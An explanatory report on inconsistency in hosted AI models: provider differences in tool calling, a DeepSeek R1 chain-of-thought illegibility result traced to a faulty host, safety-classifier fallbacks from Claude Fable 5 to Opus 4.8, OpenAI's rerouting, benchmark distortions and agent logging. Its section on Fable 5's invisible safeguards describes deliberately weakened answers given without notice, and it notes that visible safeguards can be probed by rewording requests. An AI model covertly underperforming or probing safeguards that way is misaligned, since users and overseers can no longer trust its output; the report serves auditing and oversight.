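Moonshot publishes a test for hosts of its models, now called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first version, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of the official service. It has two main measures. Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls whose arguments have the required form. The trigger score measures whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as the official service:

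F1 = 2 × B / (H + O)

Here H is the number of requests on which the host called a tool, O is the number on which the official service did, and B is the number on which both did. Perfect agreement gives 100%, but no host should expect to reach it, because the model's decisions vary between runs. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of its official service, the average score was 84% for Kimi K2 0905 and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for K2 0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

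These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Model and host | Requests with a tool call | Trigger score | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, Moonshot | 1,274 | about 84% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot | 1,958 | about 76% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |

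Compared with Moonshot's service, Nebius called tools too rarely and Chutes called them too often. The formula implies that Nebius called a tool on about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot did. An agent on Nebius would often have stopped or answered from memory when it should have looked something up. Chutes called a tool on nearly all of the requests where Moonshot did, and on about 1,700 others. With tools that send messages or delete files, needless calls could do more harm than missed ones.

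The schema failures probably have a common cause. Six entries for K2 0905, including Together's, scored between 72% and 76%, and two of the six were the standard vLLM and SGLang programs. Hosts that ran those programs without adding the check Moonshot recommends on the form of tool calls would score about the same.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable. OpenRouter has the opposite interest, since it earns money by sending customers to those hosts, but it also found large differences between them. In August 2025 it began checking whether every tool call that passed through its service was valid JSON (the standard format for structured data), named a tool the request had offered, and had arguments that matched that tool's specification. Hosts attract different customers, so OpenRouter gave large customers less weight and compared hosts within single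 applications.

Clark reports that across billions of calls, the accuracy of tool calls and the frequency of tool use varied between hosts significantly more than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter published only samples of the data to give hosts time to improve. It also introduced Exacto, an option that sends requests only to hosts that have high tool-call accuracy and a normal rate of tool use, and that few customers have blocked.

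Clark writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any host has ever deliberately lowered quality, and that performance usually improves in the weeks after a model's release as hosts correct their setups. The results for gpt-oss-120b support the second point. Between the first results and an update on 20 August 2025, Groq's result rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, as did Azure's.

### The spread in late 2026

Hosts of the same model still differ. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with a reference copy of the model. Artificial Analysis runs this copy itself, using the official weights and following the developer's instructions. The index averages three equally weighted tests, which cover tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. A score of 100% means the host matches the reference copy.

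At launch, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they parsed and formatted tool calls differently. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.

By November, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts of the model, with index scores ranging from 78% for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock. Together scored 81%, and ten of the 15 scored at least 97%. On most hosts, then, the model performs about as well as the reference copy, and on a few it is clearly worse.

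The average can hide poor tool calling, which is a serious problem for an agent. A host that scored 22% on tool calling instead of 37% would have 59% of the reference's accuracy on that test, but its index would still be 86% if it matched the reference on the other two. The index also measures only accuracy. Two hosts could solve the same share of tasks but differ in how often the model asks for permission or refuses a dangerous instruction.

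### The DeepSeek R1 case

A host's faults can be mistaken for a property of the model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Arun Jose reported that the written reasoning of several models, including the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, lapsed into nonsense. The finding mattered to people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning.

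The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively through OpenRouter and had rarely seen illegible reasoning. The paper's examples looked to him like the strings of unrelated words he had seen from badly configured servers. Jose replied that some hosts had returned legible reasoning, but that they were labelled as serving a quantized model, so he had preferred hosts without that label.

In 2026 nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code and described the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning was.

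Neither host in Jose's configuration still offered R1, so nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter choose. It split the requests between Novita and Azure. Azure's responses often had an empty final answer, apparently because the model had run out of space while still reasoning. He then ran the whole experiment on Novita alone:

| | Original run, Targon | Rerun, Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
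| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, while about a fifth of those from Targon scored 7 or more. The two hosts' mean scores differ by two points, which is far too large a gap to be chance with about 300 responses from each.

The accuracy figures helped to identify Targon as the host at fault. Novita got fewer answers wrong than Targon, but it should have got more wrong if the nonsense were R1's normal way of reasoning and Novita's copy were the damaged one. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it selects questions on which Targon happened to do badly, but Novita also got fewer wrong across all 100 questions.

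Both hosts were apparently serving R1 in fp8, so quantization doesn't explain the difference if the labels are accurate. The fault could have been in the template, the sampling settings or the low-level code. Nobody could check, because neither Targon nor DeepSeek's own service still offered R1.

Jose called the argument that bad inference setups had contaminated his results "pretty convincing" and acknowledged that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have tested the hosts' capabilities instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. But he still thought that illegible reasoning might help a model reach an answer, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

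The nonsense could be traced to Targon because Jose's code had saved the provider's name with each response, and Targon had served every request. His configuration alone would not have been enough to identify the host, since it permitted both Targon and Nebius. Another R1 run in the same collection had no record of providers. If that had been the only run, nostalgebraist could have shown that Novita's R1 was legible, but not which host had produced the illegible text.

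### What pinning a provider achieves

An operator can pin the provider so that every call in a run goes to the same host. On OpenRouter, listing providers in order of preference doesn't guarantee this, because OpenRouter allows backups by default. A provider may also offer several versions of a model under related names. DeepInfra has offered a standard and a "turbo" version of DeepSeek R1, and the operator has to give the exact name to be sure of getting a particular one.

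A run pinned to one host can't continue elsewhere if that host fails. In Artificial Analysis's November figures for gpt-oss-120b, the share of failed requests ranged from zero at several hosts to 31.6% at DeepInfra.

The best evidence of the variation that pinning removes comes from *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026). The researchers had eight open-weight models classify the ideology of sentences from British political manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0. They sent requests to 33 providers through OpenRouter and ran five model configurations on their own hardware, making about a million classifications in total. Through OpenRouter, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, the results were perfectly reproducible.

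Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict test. If each classification independently had a 1% chance of differing from the usual label, only 37% of sentences would pass. A score of 26% is therefore compatible with a model that gives its usual label almost every time.

Higton and colleagues also asked how much of the variation came from the choice of provider. The variance of a label Y can be split into two parts, where P is the provider:

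Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | P)] + Var(E[Y | P])

The first term is the average variation within a provider, and the second, the only one pinning removes, is the variation between the providers' averages. Suppose two providers share the requests equally, and each labels a sentence either "left" or "right". If one always answers "left" and the other always "right", all the variance is between providers, and pinning eliminates it. If one answers "left" 95% of the time and the other 85%, the total variance is 0.09, of which 0.0875 is within providers, so pinning would remove less than 3% of the total on average.

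For five of the eight models, most of the variance was within providers. An operator who pinned one of these models to a single provider would, on average, still see more than half of the instability. Changing server load and the rounding errors that come with it are a likely cause, and some providers may run more than one configuration under the same name.

A pinned provider can also change its setup. Azure's gpt-oss-120b changed markedly within days in August 2025, when Microsoft replaced the old software. A log with only the provider and model would not show the change. Pape and colleagues advise users of hosted models to record the date and any version or fingerprint the service returns, and to treat their results as valid for that time. Users of routers should also record the provider and model chosen for each request and whether retries or fallbacks were on.

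A pinned host can still be a bad one. Jose's R1 requests all went to a single provider, as if he had pinned it, and the results were consistently bad. An operator has to test a host before pinning it, ideally against a reference copy. Even then, pinning mainly helps an auditor attribute failures, because a run that goes wrong leaves only one host to investigate and one configuration to try to restore.

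Researchers disagree about whether a developer's own service deserves the same suspicion. In a public argument in 2026, one AI safety researcher offered odds of 100 to 1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service would not degrade a model or swap it for another. Anthropic's documentation partly supports him, since it states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name.

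Others then reported a prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 always answered correctly on Bedrock but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own service. The researcher who had offered the bet replied that he had meant deliberate, unannounced changes, and that this looked like an accident. He may be right about the companies' intentions, and deliberate substitution seems less likely when the host's reputation depends on the model. But an accidental difference can change an agent's action as much as a deliberate one, so an auditor needs to know what the service did in either case. Anthropic has acknowledged that bugs degraded some of Claude's responses in August and September 2025.

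For open-weight models, outsiders can test the developer's service against a reference copy built from the published weights. Artificial Analysis did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the reference. Outsiders can't build a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude because they don't have the weights. They can compare one authorised host with another, as in the Bedrock case, but a difference doesn't show which host is running the model as its developer intended.

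## How the model or its settings change during a run

Even when an operator has pinned a well-tested host, the harness, a router, the provider or the developer can change the model or its settings between calls in a run. Some changes save money or keep a run going when a server fails. Others are safety measures that pass risky requests to a weaker model.

### Routine reasons for a switch

Load balancing spreads calls across servers or hosts so that none is overloaded. If only two hosts offer a model, at $1 and $3 per million tokens, OpenRouter's price weighting sends nine in ten calls to the cheaper one. If the router chooses a host independently for each call, the chance that a run of 50 calls stays on the cheaper host throughout is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Both hosts use the same model weights, but their serving configurations may differ.

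Failover moves a call to another host or model after an error. In the invented run, a timeout moved call 4 to a second host and a rate limit moved call 5 to a second model. Such faults are often brief, so a substitute model may answer only one call in the middle of a run. Some services leave failover to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's API (the interface programs use to send requests to its models) returns rate-limit, overload and server errors to the caller and doesn't try another model. Any switch after such an error comes from the operator's harness or a router.

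Cost-based selection gives each request to the cheapest model that seems able to handle it. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* describes how a simple query might go to a small model and a complex task to a more expensive one, according to priorities the customer sets. The routing business is growing fast. OpenRouter had 8 million users as of May 2026, and the payments company Stripe has agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. The risk for agents is that a call that looks easy can have serious consequences. A command to delete a database is only a few words long, and a router that estimates difficulty from the latest message might well send it to a small model.

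Some model names are aliases that the developer can point at a newer version at any time. For example, "gpt-4" was an alias for the dated version "gpt-4-0613". A run that starts before such a change and finishes after it uses two models, although every request contains the same name. Operators can avoid this by requesting the dated version.

Finally, a harness may assign a cheaper model to a subagent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes complaints on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected, and that only verbose logs showed it. One user noted that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. These are users' impressions, without figures, but they describe a real weakness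 of subagents, because the main agent receives only the final answer. If a small model had wrongly reported in call 3 of the invented run that the website used clients_2, the main agent would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable public model. Classifiers, automated checks that run on every request, restrict its use in areas where Anthropic considers it dangerous. When they block a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers at launch, list three blocked areas:

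- offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits and malware
- biology and life sciences, including lab methods and molecular mechanisms
- attempts to extract the model's summarized reasoning

Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately cautious, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

For an API customer who has requested the fallback, a blocked call works like this:

1. The harness sends a request that names Fable 5 and lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback.
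2. The classifiers check the request, and can also interrupt Fable 5 while it is writing.
3. If they block the request, the API passes it to Opus 4.8 within the same call.
4. The harness receives one response, which names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered.

A customer who hasn't requested the fallback receives a refusal. The API returns the refusal with a success code, so monitoring software that looks only for errors will miss it.

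Agents are particularly likely to trigger a switch by accident. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. An agent repairing a web server could therefore lose access to Fable 5 because it opened a log containing an attacker's code, even if the user never mentioned security.

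Before passing the conversation to Opus 4.8, the API also removes Fable 5's reasoning from earlier calls, because only Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models can read it. Opus 4.8 can see what the agent has done but not the reasoning behind it. If the agent had worked out three calls earlier that it must not change a certain file, but had recorded this only in its reasoning, Opus 4.8 wouldn't know. A drop in quality after a switch may therefore come from the missing reasoning as well as from the weaker model.

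A single response can come from both models, so an auditor who assumes that only one model served each call will sometimes be wrong. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 while the harness is streaming the response, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already written. If the harness is waiting for the complete response, the API leaves out the partial text and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it.

### Which later calls switch

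After a block, later calls in the same conversation normally go straight to Opus 4.8. Each call includes the conversation history, so the text that triggered the classifier is still there, and Bricken and colleagues explain that sending it to Fable 5 again would only lead to another refusal. The API therefore records which model answered, along with a hash (a short code computed from the text) of the conversation up to that point. When a later request in that conversation also lists a fallback, the API skips Fable 5.

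Anthropic keeps the record for about an hour and warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time. An agent that waits two hours for a computation may therefore return to Fable 5. The classifiers will probably block the flagged text again if it is still in the history, but if the harness has removed it while shortening the history, Fable 5 may carry on with the task. A run can go from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and back without any change in the operator's settings.

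When a subagent triggers the block, only that subagent switches models. It has its own history, so the main agent's requests don't contain the flagged text and the API's record doesn't apply to them. Bricken and colleagues confirm that the other agents stay on Fable 5, both in customers' own systems and in Claude Code. But the subagent's answer enters the main agent's history, so the main agent could also be blocked if that answer quotes the flagged text.

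The fallback setting doesn't automatically apply to subagents either. An operator who builds an agent on the API has to include it in every request, because it can't be set for a whole account or session. If the harness includes it in the main agent's calls but leaves it out of a subagent's, the main agent will switch models when blocked, but the subagent will receive a refusal and may stop.

In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, automatic switching is on by default. After a switch, the app shows a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and keeps Opus selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user turns automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. So the same agent task could finish on Opus 4.8 in Claude Code but end in a refusal on the API.

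At launch, the automatic fallback worked on Anthropic's API and on its platform on Amazon's cloud, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers of those services had to build the retry into their own software or use a ready-made version from Anthropic's software library.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended fallbacks to other models, and the substitute now depends on the subject as well as the requested model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for two of them. In the apps, blocked requests go to these models:

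| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

When someone tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, Anthropic blocks the request outright. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on the API. The documentation does not name Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model.

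API customers can now list up to three fallback models or write "default" to let Anthropic choose. With "default" they don't have to update the list, but like an alias, it can refer to different models over time. Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing and can revise it. A blocked biology request to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 in June and now goes to Opus 5. A saved request containing "default" therefore doesn't show which model would have replaced Fable 5 on a given day. An operator who needs the request to show that has to name the fallback model.

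### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but acknowledged that legitimate work could also be rerouted.

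Unlike Anthropic's API customers, these users could be switched to another model without requesting a fallback. OpenAI also applied many of the checks to whole accounts, so a harmless run might get GPT-5.2 because of something a colleague had done on the same account, and the run's transcript wouldn't show the reason. Affected customers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

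OpenAI started rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 before it started notifying users. At first, only the latest alpha version of its command-line agent displayed a message when a request was rerouted, and OpenAI promised the same for its other programs "in the next few days". Logs of API requests did show which model had responded. During that period, someone using the ordinary version of the agent could have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for a mistake that GPT-5.2 had made.

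### What switching did to test scores

Fallbacks created a problem for organisations that test models, because a score for "Fable 5" could include answers from Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch with the fallback on, and recorded a switch in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic had put the figure at less than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible, because a set of tests with many science questions would trigger the classifiers more often than everyday use.

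Switching models in 8% or 9% of tasks leaves considerable doubt about Fable 5's own ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the score with fallback was 53%, and Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. The combined score shows only that Fable 5's accuracy on the other 91% was between 48% and 58%. The lower figure, (53 − 9) / 91, applies if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and the higher, 53 / 91, applies if it got them all wrong.

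The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18%, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The difference of 37.62 points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after Fable 5 refused them, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

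The same scoring change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index is a reasonable guide for an operator who runs typical office tasks, but it would badly mislead a biology laboratory.

A later model shows how far apart the possible scores can be. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a test named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The percentages that Vals AI published correspond to these numbers of tasks:

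| How the tasks count | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, including those with fallback help | 60 of 262 | 22.90% |
| Fallback help counts as failure | 28 of 262 | 10.69% |
| Only tasks without fallback help | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

An operator can expect a score of about 22.90% with the fallback on and about 10.69% with it off. The 41.8% score comes closest to measuring Fable 5.1 itself, but it covers only the 67 tasks the classifiers selected, which may be easier than the rest.

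A tester can also overlook a refusal. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a task that ends in a refusal normally scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this looks the same as a genuine failure, and describes an option that stops the task with an error message. The refusal rate can also depend on the harness. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code.

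During some tasks on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The benchmark consists of long professional assignments, such as converting drawings into 3D models, and gives each run up to five hours. Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Fable 5 had done alone.

The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% for those that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures are inconsistent. With a 35% share, the overall rate would be

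0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

An overall rate of 22.0% requires a fallback share of about 15%. The benchmark's own paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), confirms the 22.0% for Claude Code with Fable 5, and lists 24.0% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Its main results don't give a fallback share, and its table names only Fable 5 in the 22.0% row. The 35% may cover a different set of tasks from the 17.6%, such as every task in which a classifier flagged any message.

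The five-point lower pass rate on tasks with a mid-task switch could easily be due to chance rather than the switch. The public set has only 152 tasks, so a share of 15% to 35% is 23 to 53 tasks, and five percentage points of those is one to three tasks. The switched tasks might also have been harder to begin with.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

In all these cases, some record shows that a second model took part. A provider or a harness can also change how a model behaves without changing its name.

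In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
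| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less capable. Claude Code displayed a message about the change, and most users kept the new default, but many found the agent less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

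A bug caused the lost reasoning. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because resending it all would be slow and expensive. Instead, Claude Code deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued to act but had less and less access to its reasons for earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

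The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Someone who resumed a session on 1 April after a long break could have had both medium effort and missing reasoning, while a colleague who had set the effort to high and never paused would have had neither. Checking the model name would not have revealed the changes, because Anthropic had not replaced the model.

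All three changes were in the harness or in the requests it sent to the API, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected. An operator who had saved the complete requests could have found the new effort value, the request to clear reasoning and the added instruction. Transcripts can also show that something has changed. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her results fit Anthropic's explanation, but she could not have told from the transcripts alone whether the cause was a weaker model or a lower effort setting.

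Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes an earlier fault, in which the company's load balancing sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context limit. The fault began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong servers, so the errors were concentrated in certain conversations. One agent run could have had dozens of affected calls in a row while an identical run started a minute later had none. Saved requests would not have revealed the fault, because they would have looked the same in both runs.

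A model's safety measures can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It later restored the model with an additional cybersecurity classifier, and on 6 August it updated the biology classifier. The testing company Mercor ran the same software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, before and after the suspension. Fable 5 scored 65.5% at its first release (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026) and 54.8% after it was restored (Mercor, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*).

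Almost all of the drop came from debugging tasks based on data from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores for building and connecting systems fell by two points, and a separate test of professional office work hardly changed. This pattern supports Mercor's explanation that the new classifier mistook ordinary debugging for hacking and sent more of it to Opus 4.8. But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks switched, so other changes to the restored model could have contributed. An operator comparing a run from 10 June with one from after the suspension would find "Fable 5" in both sets of requests, even though Opus 4.8 could have handled quite different shares of the two runs.

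### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

At its launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards designed to leave no visible sign. They applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the description in the system card, the long document in which Anthropic reported its safety tests. Fable 5 would not switch to another model. It would answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful in one of three ways:

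- changing the prompt
- using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs
- using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of newly trained weights to the model

The system card disclosed the policy, but a user could not have told from a response whether Anthropic had weakened it. Seven weeks earlier, in its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degraded its models. Fine-tuning also blurs the distinction between the served model and its configuration, because the answer comes from partly different weights under the same name.

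Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the risk was negligible for most operators. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their traffic would be affected. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but an AI research company could still have received many weakened answers.

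Anthropic restricted these requests because recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the restriction. A visible safeguard must be robust because people can probe it by rewording a request until it gets through, and building a robust safeguard takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

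Critics mostly objected to the secrecy and its effect on competition. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calls losing access to a leading model in an underhand way appalling and describes Anthropic's policy as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, argues that "secret sabotage" strengthens the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI points out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. In his view, hindering everyone else would not stop the frontier from advancing and would increase the imbalance of power.

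The argument from false positives is weak, because an invisible false positive does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who gets a refusal by mistake can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on a bad design or conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. An agent would carry the weakened answer into all its later calls. This doesn't refute Anthropic's technical point that visible safeguards are easier to probe.

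Anthropic gave way within two days, telling reporters on 10 June that it would make the safeguards visible and apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would switch to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. The restriction still applies to Fable 5 and 5.1, and Anthropic has since extended it to Opus 5.5.

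## What the logs record and which calls they lose

An agent run leaves records in up to four places: the operator's harness, the router, the providers that answered the calls, and the systems the agent's tools acted on. The party in charge of each sees a different part of the run and decides what to keep.

| Record | What it can contain | What it misses | Who controls retention |
|---|---|---|---|
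| Harness log | Requests sent, responses received, tool calls and results | Retries and switches after the request leaves the harness | Operator |
| Router log | Every attempt, with the provider and model chosen | The provider's configuration, and what the agent did next | Router's owner |
| Provider log | The final prompt, the served model, the serving configuration | Calls that went to other providers | Provider |
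| Tool log | Commands that took effect, and the account that issued them | Which model asked for them | Owner of the system |

These are the facts each party can record, though it may keep far fewer. An operator who rents a finished agent service may not even have the harness log. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that users of commercial agents often see the final response but not the tool calls behind it.

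An investigator can compare an operator's logs with a provider's only while both exist. If the operator keeps its logs for 90 days and the provider deletes its own after 30, nobody can compare them after day 30.

To combine the records, the investigator needs identifiers that they share. OpenTelemetry represents each step of a run as a span, which has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it, and a trace identifier shared by the whole run. The spans can be linked this way only if every part of the agent passes the identifiers on. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. If the agents passed the trace identifier to one another, the investigator could use it to join the logs directly.

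A trace identifier can link a call to the provider's log only if the provider stored it. Investigators usually use the response identifier, which the provider returns with its answer. Tool logs are harder to link to model calls, because a database may record only a time, an account and a command. The investigator then has to match the command to a model call by its timing.

### The OpenTelemetry fields

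OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls give every field a requirement level. These were the main ones in April 2026:

| Field | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Provider | Required |
| Requested model | Required if available |
| Conversation identifier | Required if available |
| Seed | Required if the request includes one |
| Served model | Recommended |
| Response identifier | Recommended |
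| Temperature, top-p and other sampling parameters | Recommended |
| Token counts | Recommended |
| Prompt, response, system instructions, tool definitions | Only if the operator opts in |
| Tool arguments and results | Only if the operator opts in |

A logging tool can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions without ever recording which model served a call. If it does record the model, the conventions require the exact name of the one that was used, but the tool can normally only copy the name given in the response.

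By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses because it is large and often sensitive. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. The conventions still list a common format for these references as a "TODO". The default also leaves out tool arguments, so a log of the invented run would show that the agent called a deletion tool but not which database it named.

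The fields for sampling parameters stay empty if the harness leaves those settings to the provider. The general table also has no field for numerical precision, serving software or reasoning effort. An operator who relied on these fields alone would have missed the lower effort setting in Claude Code in March 2026.

OpenTelemetry still gives the conventions the status "Development", so names and definitions may change. The companion document for whole agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has the same status. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions. They moved there in June 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Existing tools are supposed to keep producing the older fields until the user opts in to the newer ones,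 so two tools in one run may record the same fact under different names.

### How Anthropic's responses reveal a fallback

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a call and another model answers, the API's response can show the switch in three places. The model field names the model that answered. A fallback block in the content marks where one model took over from another and names both. The usage.iterations list records the model and token counts for each attempt. In the sample response from Bricken and colleagues, Fable 5 read 408 tokens and wrote none, and Opus 4.8 then read 412 and wrote 264.

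| What happened | Model field | Fallback block | Fallback entry in usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | No | No |
| Block before any output, no streaming | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Block before any output, streaming | Opus 4.8 | No event in the stream | Yes |
| Block partway through a streamed answer | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Call sent straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |

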